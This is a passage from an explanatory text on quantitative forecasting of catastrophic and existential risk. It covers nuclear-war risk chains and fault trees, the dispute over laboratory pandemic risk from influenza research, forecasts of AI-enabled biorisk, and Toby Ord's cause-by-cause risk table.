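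### A chain based on the Cuban missile crisis

In 2008 Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer best known for cryptography, published what he believed was the first quantitative risk analysis of nuclear deterrence. He considered only one route to war, in which a crisis over Cuba grows into full-scale war between the United States and Russia. He explains the four steps in this route in a course handout, *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012).

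The first step is an event that could start such a crisis. Hellman counted three between 1960 and 2010: the American missiles placed in Turkey from 1961, President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and the American missile defence system in Eastern Europe. Three events in fifty years is a rate of 6% a year. Only the first led to a crisis, in 1962, so he gave the second step a probability of one third.

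The third step is the use of a nuclear weapon during the crisis. This has never happened, so Hellman relied on what the participants in 1962 believed. President Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, thought they were about 1%, and another adviser, Douglas Dillon, saw no real risk of a nuclear exchange. Hellman chose a range of 10% to 50%. He gave the optimists little weight because they did not know that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, or that Soviet troops on the island had nuclear weapons they could use against an invasion. For the last step, from the first nuclear weapon to full-scale war, he used 10% to 50% again. The results are

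Low: 0.06 × 1/3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0002 a year

High: 0.06 × 1/3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005 a year

or 0.02% to 0.5% a year. Over a lifetime of 78 years, that is a risk of between 1.5% and about one in three. Hellman calls this a lower bound, because crises elsewhere could also lead to war. His estimate for all causes together is about 1% a year.

The chain relies on less historical data than it seems to, because multiplying the first two factors cancels out the three potential causes and leaves one crisis in fifty years. One crisis in that time is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.05% to 11% a year. Baum and colleagues think Hellman should have used ranges for the first two factors as well.

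Beard and colleagues accuse Hellman of openly picking evidence to avoid appearing alarmist. This is a fair description of his last step. He thought Kennedy might have meant full-scale war, in which case the third step already includes the fourth and the annual risk is 0.2% to 1%, but he applied the fourth step's factor anyway. His treatment of Bundy, however, raised the estimate. Using Bundy's 1% in the third step would reduce the low end to 0.002% a year, a tenth of Hellman's "lower bound".

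### A fault tree for false alarms

A country could also start a nuclear war by mistaking a false alarm for a real attack and launching what it thought was a counterattack. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) presents a fault tree for such a war between the United States and Russia.

Barrett and colleagues based their analysis on the American warning system. When a sensor detects a possible missile launch, officers hold a conference to check it. If a second type of sensor seems to confirm the launch, they hold a second conference to assess the threat. If they are still confident that the attack is real, they brief the president, who may have only minutes to decide whether to launch. In each year from 1977 to 1983, American officers held between 43 and 255 conferences of the first kind and either none or two of the second. Barrett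 and colleagues knew of no American alarm that had reached the president in this way, but they knew of one that had reached Russia's leaders. In 1995, Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible submarine-launched missile, and the leaders decided not to respond.

The tree has separate branches for calm periods and crises, since leaders in a crisis are more likely to believe an alarm and may act on weaker evidence. It also separates ordinary false alarms from nuclear terrorist attacks that look like attacks by the other country. Barrett and colleagues based their estimate of the yearly chance of a crisis partly on Hellman, with 2% as the most likely value and 6% as the highest.

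They then had to estimate the chance of things that had never happened. They began by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then used Bayes' theorem to take account of each occasion when the event could have happened but did not. After *n* such occasions, the average estimate is

1 / (n + 2)

The model bases the probability of a launch in response to a convincing false alarm in calm times on one case, the Norwegian rocket, which gives an average of one third. It has no cases for a crisis, so the average there is one half. These numbers are high because there is so little data, and they contain almost no information about how leaders behave.

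The model's average estimate of the risk of inadvertent nuclear war was 2% a year, with a median of 0.9% and a 90% range of 0.02% to 7%. If leaders would never launch in response to a false alarm in calm times, the average falls to 1% and the median to 0.3%. Terrorism added little to the estimated risk.

Halving the number of false alarms may also lower the formula's estimate of risk only slightly, because officers have then had fewer chances to show that they catch them. Suppose there were 30 serious false alarms in 37 years and none reached the country's leader. The estimated chance that the next one will is 1/32, so such alarms should reach a leader at a rate of (30/37) × (1/32), or 2.5% a year. With only 15 alarms, the chance for each one is 1/17, and the rate is 2.4% a year. Barrett and colleagues saw a milder version of this effect in their own results.

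The model's estimate passes a check against history. Going 37 years without an inadvertent war rules out, with 95% confidence, an annual probability above 8%. But an estimate forty times higher or lower than Hellman's low figure would also pass.

The model is more useful for comparing precautions than for estimating the total risk. If one country credibly kept its missile submarines far from the other's coast, the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.5% a year, and if both did, to 0.3%. Missiles would take longer to arrive, so officers would have more time to recognise a false alarm. The chance that a leader launches is a factor in all three figures, so an error in it affects the comparison less than it affects the total.

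### Fourteen routes to nuclear war

Hellman's chain and the false-alarm tree each leave out most of the ways a nuclear war could begin. Baum and colleagues tried to include all the important ones, for every nuclear-armed country. They first divided nuclear wars by what the country that strikes first believes. It may know that nobody has attacked it with nuclear weapons, or it may wrongly think that somebody has. The overall rate is then

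rate of serious threats × chance that each leads to a first strike

\+ rate of false beliefs × chance that each leads to "retaliation"

They divided these two branches into 14 scenarios and listed 60 historical incidents under them.

| How the war begins | Scenarios | Example of an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate first strike | Direct war, proxy war or crisis, each with intentional or unintended escalation (6) | The 1969 border conflict between China and the Soviet Union, in which both made nuclear threats |
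| Mistaken retaliation after a nuclear explosion | Unauthorised use, a bomb built by a non-state group, an accident at home or an accident abroad (4) | Two bombs fell from a damaged American bomber over North Carolina in 1961 |
| Mistaken retaliation after a false alarm | Military exercise, other real event, human error or technical fault (4) | A technician loaded a training tape into a live American warning computer in 1979 |

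The top-level division is exhaustive, since a country that strikes first either believes it is already under nuclear attack or does not. As in a reactor tree, the lower levels are exhaustive only if the analysts thought of every scenario. Baum and colleagues offer to add any scenario found later instead of including a residual category.

Real events do not fit neatly into the scenarios. The Cuban missile crisis belongs under several of them, so a forecaster who adds up the scenarios' probabilities must avoid counting its danger more than once. The crash of an American bomber in Greenland is listed as an accident on home soil, even though Greenland is Danish territory, and the list of accidents abroad is empty. An empty list is only weak evidence that a scenario is unlikely, because the researchers did not search equally hard for every kind of incident.

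Baum and colleagues gave no probability of nuclear war. They thought any figure would involve a lot of guesswork, mainly because nobody can say how close each incident came to war.

### Turning near misses into probabilities

The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If the risk were 1% a year, the chance of 66 years without a nuclear war would still be 52%. Hellman argues in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that near misses can provide some of the missing evidence. He compares each year to a coin toss that has always come up tails, and says it matters whether the coin fell flat or teetered on its edge first.

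His example is the Concorde, a supersonic airliner that had no fatal crashes before July 2000. Its tyres had failed at least ten times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than 10% of the failures had punctured a fuel tank. That month a burst tyre ruptured a tank, the leaking fuel caught fire and the plane crashed. Analysts could have estimated the probabilities of a tyre failure and a punctured tank from the Concorde's own record, and those of a fire and a crash from fires on other aircraft.

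For nuclear war, the equivalent calculation is to estimate the probability that each incident would have ended in the use of a nuclear weapon, add these probabilities up and divide by the number of years. The probabilities are hard to estimate. In October 1962, the American navy dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. By some accounts, the captain ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of using it. Hellman thinks a probability of around 25% is reasonable, since one of the two officers wanted to fire. But Baum and colleagues report that the submarine's communications officer later said the crew had never come close to launching the torpedo on purpose.

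An estimate of 25% for this one incident adds about 0.4% a year to the estimated rate of nuclear use over 66 years, while an estimate of 1% adds 0.015%. Specialists disagree just as much about the record as a whole. Baum and colleagues note that Patricia Lewis and others argued in 2014 that many incidents came quite close to nuclear war, while Bruno Tertrais argued in 2017 that none since the Second World War had.

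A long list of near misses can also be evidence of safety. If ten incidents had each carried an independent 25% chance of nuclear use, the chance of avoiding it in all ten would have been about 6%. Either the world was very lucky, or the typical incident was less dangerous than that. The argument is weaker for a war that would have killed everyone, because nobody would have been left to compile the list, but people would have survived the firing of a single nuclear torpedo.

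The political scientist Andrew Bennett thinks a fuller list of close calls could help set a lower bound on the risk, though not estimate it precisely. Even a lower bound requires judging how dangerous at least some of the incidents were.

### Two forecasts from the war in Ukraine

In the autumn of 2022, while Russia was losing ground in Ukraine and President Vladimir Putin was making nuclear threats, two forecasts multiplied similar chains of probabilities and reached very different answers. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *Why I think there's a one-in-six chance* (2022), estimated the risk of an imminent global nuclear war at 16.8%. He multiplied a 30% chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, an 80% chance that NATO would respond with a conventional attack on Russian forces, and a 70% chance that the fighting would then escalate to a global nuclear war.

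The other forecast came from Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record. In March, Samotsvety (2022) had advised people not to leave London and other big cities. In October, it asked seven forecasters to estimate the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, that nuclear conflict would then spread beyond Ukraine, and that London would then be hit. They gave one set of estimates allowing up to a month for each step and another allowing up to a year.

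| Step | Tegmark | Samotsvety, a month per step | Samotsvety, a year per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia uses a nuclear weapon in Ukraine | 30% | 5.3% | 16% |
| NATO attacks Russian forces with conventional weapons | 80% | – | – |
| Nuclear war spreads beyond Ukraine | 70% (global war) | 2.5% | 9.6% |
| London is hit | – | 14% | 23% |
| All steps | 16.8% | 0.02% | 0.36% |

A global nuclear war would almost certainly reach London, so the bottom row is a reasonable comparison. Tegmark's total is about 46 times Samotsvety's yearly figure. The first step, Russia using a nuclear weapon, accounts for little of this difference. Tegmark's 30% is less than twice Samotsvety's 16%, and two of the seven forecasters gave more than 30%. A former senior American official had told a member of the group that the chance was 20% by the end of the year. Most of the difference comes from the estimates of what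 would happen after Russia had used a nuclear weapon. Tegmark's remaining steps multiply to 56%, about 25 times Samotsvety's 2.2%.

Tegmark expected NATO to attack because its leaders had made strongly worded threats. Samotsvety's forecasters mostly thought that Russia would choose a small weapon or a demonstration, and that both sides would then try hard to avoid a wider war. Some of Tegmark's readers agreed with them. One put the chance of a NATO attack at 25%, and another put the chance that such an attack would lead to escalation at 2–5%. Even with Tegmark's own 30%, those two numbers give a total of 0.15% to 0.4%, close to Samotsvety's.

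Samotsvety's low figure also combines very different forecasts. On the yearly questions, answers ranged from 0.5% to 42% for the first step, from 0.001% to 40% for the second and from 1% to almost 100% for the third. Multiplying the highest answers gives 16.8%, exactly Tegmark's total. One forecaster worried about using conditional probabilities at all, because nobody would know how other countries would react once one had broken the taboo on nuclear weapons.

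As a check, Samotsvety also asked its forecasters directly for the chance that London would be hit in October. The combined answer was 0.066%, more than three times the result of the monthly chain, although the chain allowed up to three months. Part of the gap may come from routes the chain leaves out, such as a false alarm without any nuclear attack in Ukraine. The forecasters' answers may also have been inconsistent.

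Russia did not use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine over the following year, which counts only slightly against Tegmark's forecast. A year without nuclear use had a 70% chance on his estimate of 30% and an 84% chance on Samotsvety's estimate of 16%. If the two estimates had seemed equally likely to be right for that year, the probability that Tegmark's was right should fall from 50% to about 45%, and Samotsvety's should rise to about 55%. Tegmark's forecast is also hard to score because he set no deadline for "imminent". The first step never happened, so the later steps, which account for most of the disagreement, were not tested.

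Hellman (2022) also raised his estimate because of the war. *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* compared the earlier risk to playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years, and the new risk to playing it once a year for as long as the war lasted. With a six-chamber gun, the risk rises from about 1% a year to 17%. Even at the higher rate, the chance of three years without a nuclear war would be 58%.

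### More recent expert forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a larger group for a study published in 2024. The median nuclear expert put the chance of nuclear weapons killing at least 10 million people by 2045 at 5%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. Spread evenly over the period, these are about 0.24% and 0.05% a year. Hellman's 1% a year would give 19% by 2045. The experts' annual figure is within the range he calculated for Cuban crises alone, although their question covered every cause and any pair of countries.

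The result also depends on how a forecaster combines estimates. Samotsvety cites a 2019 analysis by Luisa Rodríguez of the risk of a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia. The ordinary average of the estimates she collected was 0.38% a year, while the geometric mean of the odds, which gives less weight to a few high answers, was 0.13%.

### From nuclear war to extinction

The events in these forecasts all fall well short of an existential catastrophe. Baum and colleagues count any nuclear attack by one state on another, Samotsvety asked about one city, and even 10 million deaths would be about one person in 800. For a nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe, it would have to burn many cities, and the fires would have to send enough soot into the upper atmosphere to block sunlight for years, an effect known as nuclear winter. Harvests would then have to fail so badly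 that famine killed everyone or left survivors who could never rebuild.

Barrett and colleagues cite research suggesting that a large nuclear war between the United States and Russia could severely reduce food production for years, and perhaps lead to the collapse of civilisation or even extinction. Hellman cites studies in which a war between India and Pakistan, which together have about 300 nuclear weapons, kills up to a billion people worldwide through its effects on crops. That would be the worst disaster in history, but about seven billion people would survive.

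Climate modellers disagree about how much soot from a nuclear war would reach the upper atmosphere. Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a war between India and Pakistan and found that much less would do so than Alan Robock's group had calculated. Robock's group replied that the simulated city contained too little fuel to produce a firestorm.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century is 20%. Given such a war, the chance of a severe nuclear winter might be anywhere from 10% to 90%. Given such a winter, the chance that famine kills most of humanity might be 10% to 50%, and the chance that the survivors then die out or never recover might be 0.1% to 10%. The existential risk is then between 0.0002% and 0.9%, a 4,500-fold range that comes entirely from uncertainty about the steps after war. The last step contributes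 the most to that range, and none of the 60 incidents is evidence about it.

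## Estimating the risk of a man-made pandemic

Forecasters know more about the first step towards a man-made pandemic than about the first step towards nuclear war, because laboratories keep records of accidental infections. In 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments that might make influenza and two coronaviruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals, and despite these records, scientists disagreed about how risky the influenza work was. Both sides based their estimates on the same short chain of events, in which a laboratory worker catches the virus and the infection then escapes control and spreads around the world, but the estimates differed by a factor of about 40 million.

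### The first estimate

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause and offered a calculation to show that a rough estimate was possible. For the first step, they used reports from American laboratories that handle especially dangerous pathogens. Between 2004 and 2010, these recorded four infections in high-containment laboratories over 2,044 laboratory-years, a rate of about 0.2% a year. For the second step, one simulation gave a 10–20% chance that an infected worker would start an uncontrolled outbreak, and simpler models gave anything from 5% to 60%. The chance of a pandemic is then

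Low: 0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001 per laboratory-year

High: 0.002 × 0.6 = 0.0012 per laboratory-year

or roughly 0.01% to 0.1%.

Lipsitch and Inglesby also estimated that the pandemic would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. Past influenza pandemics infected 24–38% of the world's population, and they assumed that between 1% and 60% of those infected would die. The 60% figure is close to the death rate among known human cases of H5N1 bird flu. Multiplying their inputs gives between 17 million and 1.6 billion deaths, so the 2 million is probably a mistake.

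Even the estimated infection rate depends heavily on the choice of records. A US government institute reported three infections in 634,500 hours of high-containment work, or about 1% a year for each full-time worker. The first set of records gives only 0.006% a year for each person with access to a laboratory. The two rates differ more than 150-fold, partly because many people with access spend little time inside.

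Lipsitch and Inglesby wrote that their figure might be too high because, among other reasons, the laboratories concerned take extra precautions and a virus that spreads among animals might not spread among people. They wrote that it might also be too low, for example because the 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories at other levels of containment, whose infections they did not count.

### Fouchier's 33 billion years

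Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam who ran some of the disputed experiments, objected that historical averages ignored the precautions in laboratories like his. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), he kept the chain but multiplied each step by further factors. The table converts his figures to a laboratory with ten staff, like his own.

| Input | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Reduction |
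|---|---|---|---|
| Infections per laboratory-year in the records | 0.2% | 0.014% | 14-fold |
| Extra containment and training | – | × 0.1 | 10-fold |
| Vaccination of staff | – | × 0.35 | 3-fold |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | – | × 0.2 | 5-fold |
| Chance that an infection spreads | 5–60% | 5–60% | None |
| Infected worker gives off less virus | – | × 0.01 | 100-fold |
| Quarantine | – | × 0.01 | 100-fold |
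| Virus spreads less well among people | – | × 0.5 | 2-fold |
| Result per laboratory-year | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 400 billion to 1 in 33 billion | About 40 million-fold |

Fouchier's starting rate is lower partly because none of the recorded infections involved a virus, so he used "less than one" infection in 70,000 person-years instead of four. He concluded that his laboratory would cause an outbreak far less than once in 33 billion years, and called the risk negligible because the Earth is about 5 billion years old.

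### Where the gap comes from

Most of the difference comes from three round factors, 10, 100 and 100, which multiply to 100,000. The other factors together contribute only about 400. Fouchier admitted that nobody had measured how well the individual containment measures worked, and assumed that together they cut infections at least tenfold. He also assumed that a vaccinated and treated worker would give off a hundredth as much virus as an untreated one. He had a clearer reason for the second factor of 100, since quarantine would cut a worker's contacts over five days from about 100 to at most one.

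Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, examined each of these factors. They knew of no evidence that virus laboratories have fewer accidents than bacteria laboratories. Fouchier had left out the bacterial infections but still counted the years people spent working with bacteria, which makes the rate look lower than it is. They added that seeing no infections in *n* years does not show that the rate is below 1/*n*, because the usual 95% upper limit is 3/*n*.

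They also accused Fouchier of counting some protections twice, because many of the workers in the original records already had vaccines and prompt treatment. They estimated from clinical studies that vaccination and drugs would make an infected worker five to eight times less infectious, not 100 times.

A more basic problem is that Fouchier's factors depend on one another. Drugs and quarantine help only if somebody notices the exposure. They may not help at all if the virus infects someone in another laboratory that has not prepared for it. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff moved dangerous material out of containment because they wrongly thought it was safe.

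The simulation that Lipsitch and Inglesby used gave a 5–15% chance that nobody would detect an escape. If one infection in ten goes unnoticed, and unnoticed infections spread as easily as they assumed, the overall chance of spread is at least 0.1 × 5–60%, or 0.5–6%, however well quarantine works in the other nine cases. This is 2,000 times Fouchier's figure of 0.00025–0.003%. An unnoticed infection is a common-cause failure, because it makes several protections fail at once.

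The dispute over the last factor was also about the value of the research. Fouchier argued that a virus adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well among people. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that the experiments were meant to help officials recognise which wild viruses threatened people. They reasoned that if only a quarter of the laboratory strains were dangerous to humans, the risk would fall to a quarter of their estimate, but officials relying on the results would be wrong at least three times out of four.

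Fouchier pointed out that nobody had recorded an infection in a decade of such studies. But if six laboratories had each worked for ten years with a 0.2% annual risk of infection, the chance of no infections would have been 89%.

Fouchier (2015) later conceded, in *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"*, that the factor of 10 needed more analysis and that vaccines were not readily available for some strains. He also accepted that biosafety measures can't stop someone from deliberately taking a virus out of a laboratory, though he said his own had security measures against this.

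Such omissions might make Fouchier's argument badly wrong. If the chance of that is 1 in 1,000, and the risk in that case is 1 in 10,000 per laboratory-year, the formula of Ord and colleagues gives a combined risk of about 1 in 10 million per laboratory-year. This is more than 3,000 times Fouchier's highest figure.

Fouchier's precautions should still reduce the risk. If containment prevents nine infections in ten, and quarantine stops nine in ten of the rest from spreading, Lipsitch and Inglesby's range falls a hundredfold, to between 1 in a million and about 1 in 100,000. That is still about 400,000 times Fouchier's estimate.

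### From one laboratory to many

A risk that looks small for one laboratory in one year can be substantial for a whole field. Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, took the same 0.2% infection rate and applied it to ten laboratories working for ten years:

1 − (1 − 0.002)¹⁰⁰ = 0.18

or an 18% chance of at least one escape. In their worst case, the annual rate was 2.4%, which raises the chance of an escape to 91%. They combined this with a 30% chance that an escape would start a pandemic and got 27%.

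The 27% is hard to defend. The 2.4% came from a government assessment of a planned laboratory in Kansas, and concerned the escape of foot-and-mouth disease, which affects livestock. The assessors first put the chance of an escape at about 70% over 50 years, and later cut this to 0.11%. A National Research Council committee criticised the new figure for assuming too little human error and mishandling the dependence between steps. Lipsitch and Inglesby made similar criticisms of Fouchier's calculation.

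Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, tried to show that the risk was unacceptable even at Fouchier's infection rate of one in a million per laboratory-year. At that rate, 30 laboratories working for ten years would have a 0.03% chance of an escape. Klotz assumed a 10% chance that an escape would cause a pandemic, and 140 million deaths if it did, which gives an expected toll of 4,200 deaths. Fouchier replied that only a little more than a handful of laboratories did such work, and that Klotz had given no reason for rejecting Fouchier's much lower estimate of spread. Even with Fouchier's highest figure for spread, the expected toll falls to about one death.

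Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) explain in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk* that the US National Institutes of Health hired their firm, Gryphon Scientific, for an independent assessment. Gryphon estimated the chance that an accident in this kind of research in the United States would cause a global pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1% a year.

Gryphon's estimate is much closer to Lipsitch and Inglesby's than to Fouchier's. The three can be compared roughly using Klotz's count of 15 laboratories affected by the funding pause. For 15 laboratories, Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures imply a risk of 0.15% to 1.5% a year, which is 15 to 75 times Gryphon's. Fouchier's figures imply a risk of at most 1 in 2 billion a year, about 1/40,000 of Gryphon's lowest figure.

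### From a pandemic to extinction

Even a pandemic that killed 1.4 billion people would leave most of humanity alive. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide the path to extinction into three phases, which they call origin, scaling and endgame. By the chain rule, the probability of extinction from a given risk is

p = c × g × e

where c is the probability that the risk causes a catastrophe at all, g the probability that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e the probability that a global catastrophe of this kind ends in extinction.

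They also classify risks by how each phase happens. A catastrophe may originate naturally or through the actions of a few people or many, who may have intended the harm, foreseen it without intending it, or not foreseen it. The damage may be global from the start, grow in one or two huge jumps, or spread in many smaller steps. In the endgame, the catastrophe may kill everyone directly or ruin the environment or some capability that people need to survive in the long run.

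A man-made pandemic could begin with an accidental escape from a laboratory or a malicious release by terrorists. In both cases, the pathogen would spread from person to person, which gives governments time to respond. It would have to reach everyone, including submarine crews and isolated peoples, to cause extinction directly. Preventing laboratory accidents would not stop terrorists, but isolated, self-sufficient refuges could protect people from either kind of pandemic.

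Halving any one of the three probabilities halves the total, so the best target is whichever is easiest to halve. A probability close to 1 is seldom the easiest. For a large asteroid, g is nearly 1 because the damage is global almost at once, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend spending on deflection and food supplies instead. They acknowledge that their analysis leaves out interactions between defences. For instance, travel restrictions may slow a pandemic but also delay research on a treatment.

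The influenza dispute was about c and g. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) goes further and estimates the chance of extinction, using a survey, a model of laboratory research and an extrapolation from past attacks and wars.

| Basis of the estimate | Calculation | Extinction risk per century |
|---|---|---|
| Survey at a 2008 conference | Median answer for engineered pandemics | 2% (by 2100) |
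| Laboratory research | 0.016–0.8% chance of a pandemic each year × 1/10,000 | 0.00016–0.008% |
| Terrorism | 1 attack a year × 0.000014 × 0.1 | 0.014% |
| War | 0.5 wars a year × 0.0001 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.005% |

For their laboratory estimate, Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled Gryphon's range to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied it by four because they assumed that the United States does a quarter of the world's relevant research. They also assumed that one in 10,000 such pandemics would lead to an existential catastrophe.

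For terrorism, they used a power law, a statistical pattern in which events become rarer at a constant rate as they get larger. In the data on chemical and biological attacks, an attack that kills ten times as many people is about a third as likely. If the pattern holds far beyond anything on record, the chance that an attack kills more than 5 billion people is

5,000,000,000^(−0.5) = 0.000014

They then assumed that one such attack in ten would eventually lead to extinction. They calculated the risk from war in a similar way, but also multiplied by 0.1 for the chance that biological weapons cause the deaths.

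The highest estimate is 12,500 times the lowest. Part of this gap comes from scope, since the survey covered every kind of engineered pandemic and the laboratory model covered only one field of research. Laboratory research, terrorism and war are closer to separate scenarios, so a forecaster should add their risks. Even so, the highest figures for these three add up to less than 0.03%, about a seventieth of the survey's answer. Millett and Snyder-Beattie warned that their models based on past data leave out what they saw as the main source of future risk, technology that makes biological weapons easier to build.

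The figures for the last step have the least support. Millett and Snyder-Beattie called their figure of 1 in 10,000 "somewhat arbitrary", though they meant it to be very conservative. Replacing it with 1 in 100 would raise the laboratory estimate a hundredfold, and no one could tell from the infection records which figure is more accurate.

They argued that policymakers could act despite this uncertainty. If future generations count fully, reducing extinction risk is at least 100 times more cost-effective than reducing smaller biological threats, even on the lowest estimate. But if policymakers discount future benefits by 5% a year, saving a year of life costs at most $52,000 according to the survey and at least $330,000 according to the laboratory model. Rich countries typically consider health care spending reasonable below about $100,000 per year of life saved.

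### AI as a milestone

Past accidents and attacks are little guide to how AI might change the risk. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, by accident or on purpose. They gave estimates with and without certain advances.

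The median expert's estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if, by early 2026, an AI system could match the best of several teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The superforecasters gave similar answers. Most participants did not expect AI to reach this milestone until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model reached it by April 2025, according to tests that the institute ran with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio.

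By the law of total probability, an expert who gave both median answers must have put the chance of reaching the milestone by early 2026 at 20% or less, because 0.2 × 1.5% is already 0.3%. Medians from a group need not fit together this way, but the experts' dates for the milestone also suggest that they thought reaching it early was unlikely.

The forecasters also expected safeguards to help. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against attempts to bypass safety rules and the law required companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. These figures are forecasts of how well the safeguards would work, and nobody has tested them against real attacks.

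Reaching the milestone did not show that the risk had risen to 1.5%. A high test score is an indicator rather than a necessary step, and an AI that answers questions well may still help a beginner little in a laboratory. The non-profit Active Site tested this by giving 153 novices eight weeks to attempt basic laboratory tasks. Of those with internet access alone, 6.6% completed all three core tasks, compared with 5.2% of those who could also use AI models from the summer of 2025, a difference that was not statistically significant.

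The institute had asked 77 forecasters to predict the results before they came out. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median forecast for the group with AI was 27%, five times the actual figure. Superforecasters predicted 16% and virologists 40%. These forecasters overestimated how much AI would help in practice, whereas the experts in the earlier study had underestimated how soon it would pass a written test.

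These 77 forecasters gave a median of 0.3% for the risk of a large man-made outbreak in 2028, the same as the experts in the earlier study. By then, o3 had already reached the milestone that the experts had said would raise the risk to 1.5%. The comparison is imperfect, because the groups differed and the second question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. But it suggests that people may not revise their forecasts as much as their conditional answers imply. Individual forecasts varied widely, with a quarter at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more.

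After seeing the trial's results, 65 of the forecasters answered again, and their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial in 2026 found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without. Their median prediction was that 7% of novices with AI would succeed in such a trial, rising to 11% by 2030.

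## Dividing existential risk by cause

The calculations for reactors, nuclear war and pandemics each cover a single danger. To estimate existential risk as a whole, a forecaster can list the possible causes, add an entry for everything else and give each entry a probability. This is the simplest exhaustive scenario decomposition, and it requires no model of how any of the catastrophes would happen.

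### Ord's one in six

The best-known list of this kind is in *The Precipice* (2020), by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord gave his own estimates of the chance that each cause would lead to an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years.

| Cause | Chance in 100 years | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unforeseen man-made risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
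| Other man-made risks | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1 million | 0.0001% |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1 billion | 0.0000001% |
| Ord's total | 1 in 6 | 17% |

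The entries add up to 19%, or about 1 in 5.3. If the causes were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 17.8%, or about 1 in 5.6. Ord's one in six is slightly lower than both, but the difference is tiny compared with the uncertainty in his figures, since he wrote that each could easily be three times too high or too low. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, the researcher Michael Aird thought even that range sounded too precise for the subject.

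The entry for AI makes up more than half of the sum. If that entry is too high or too low by up to a factor of three, the sum could be anywhere from 12% to 39%. Tripling the entry for nuclear war would add only 0.2 percentage points.

Two entries cover what the others leave out. "Other man-made risks" groups five known dangers: dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. Since these share a 2% risk, at least one must account for 0.4% or more, four times Ord's figure for nuclear war. "Unforeseen man-made risks" is the true residual category, and Ord rated it 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war. Aird found both entries surprisingly high compared with the rest. The table has no residual entry for natural hazards, but one is hardly necessary, because humanity's long survival limits how high the total natural risk can be, including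 the risk from hazards nobody has thought of.

The AI entry is large and vague. Aird could not tell whether it covered only AI systems that pursue their own goals, or also systems that obey a malicious owner or upset the nuclear balance as a side effect. If the entry excludes misuse, it is unclear where else in the table misuse belongs, and the list may not be exhaustive.

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord reviewed how the main risks had changed. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, partly because the world was no longer on the worst emissions path. Climate scientists had also narrowed the likely range of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which made extreme warming less likely. He thought the nuclear risk had risen because of the war in Ukraine, a probable new arms race and the loss of a foundation that had provided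 about 45% of the funding for work on arms reduction. For pandemics and AI, he thought some changes had raised the risk and others had lowered it.

He gave no new numbers, explaining that he had usually rounded the old ones to the nearest factor of ten and that none of the risks had changed by that much. With rounding this coarse, the risk of nuclear war could double without changing the rounded figure.

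### The Oxford survey and the Ragnarök questions

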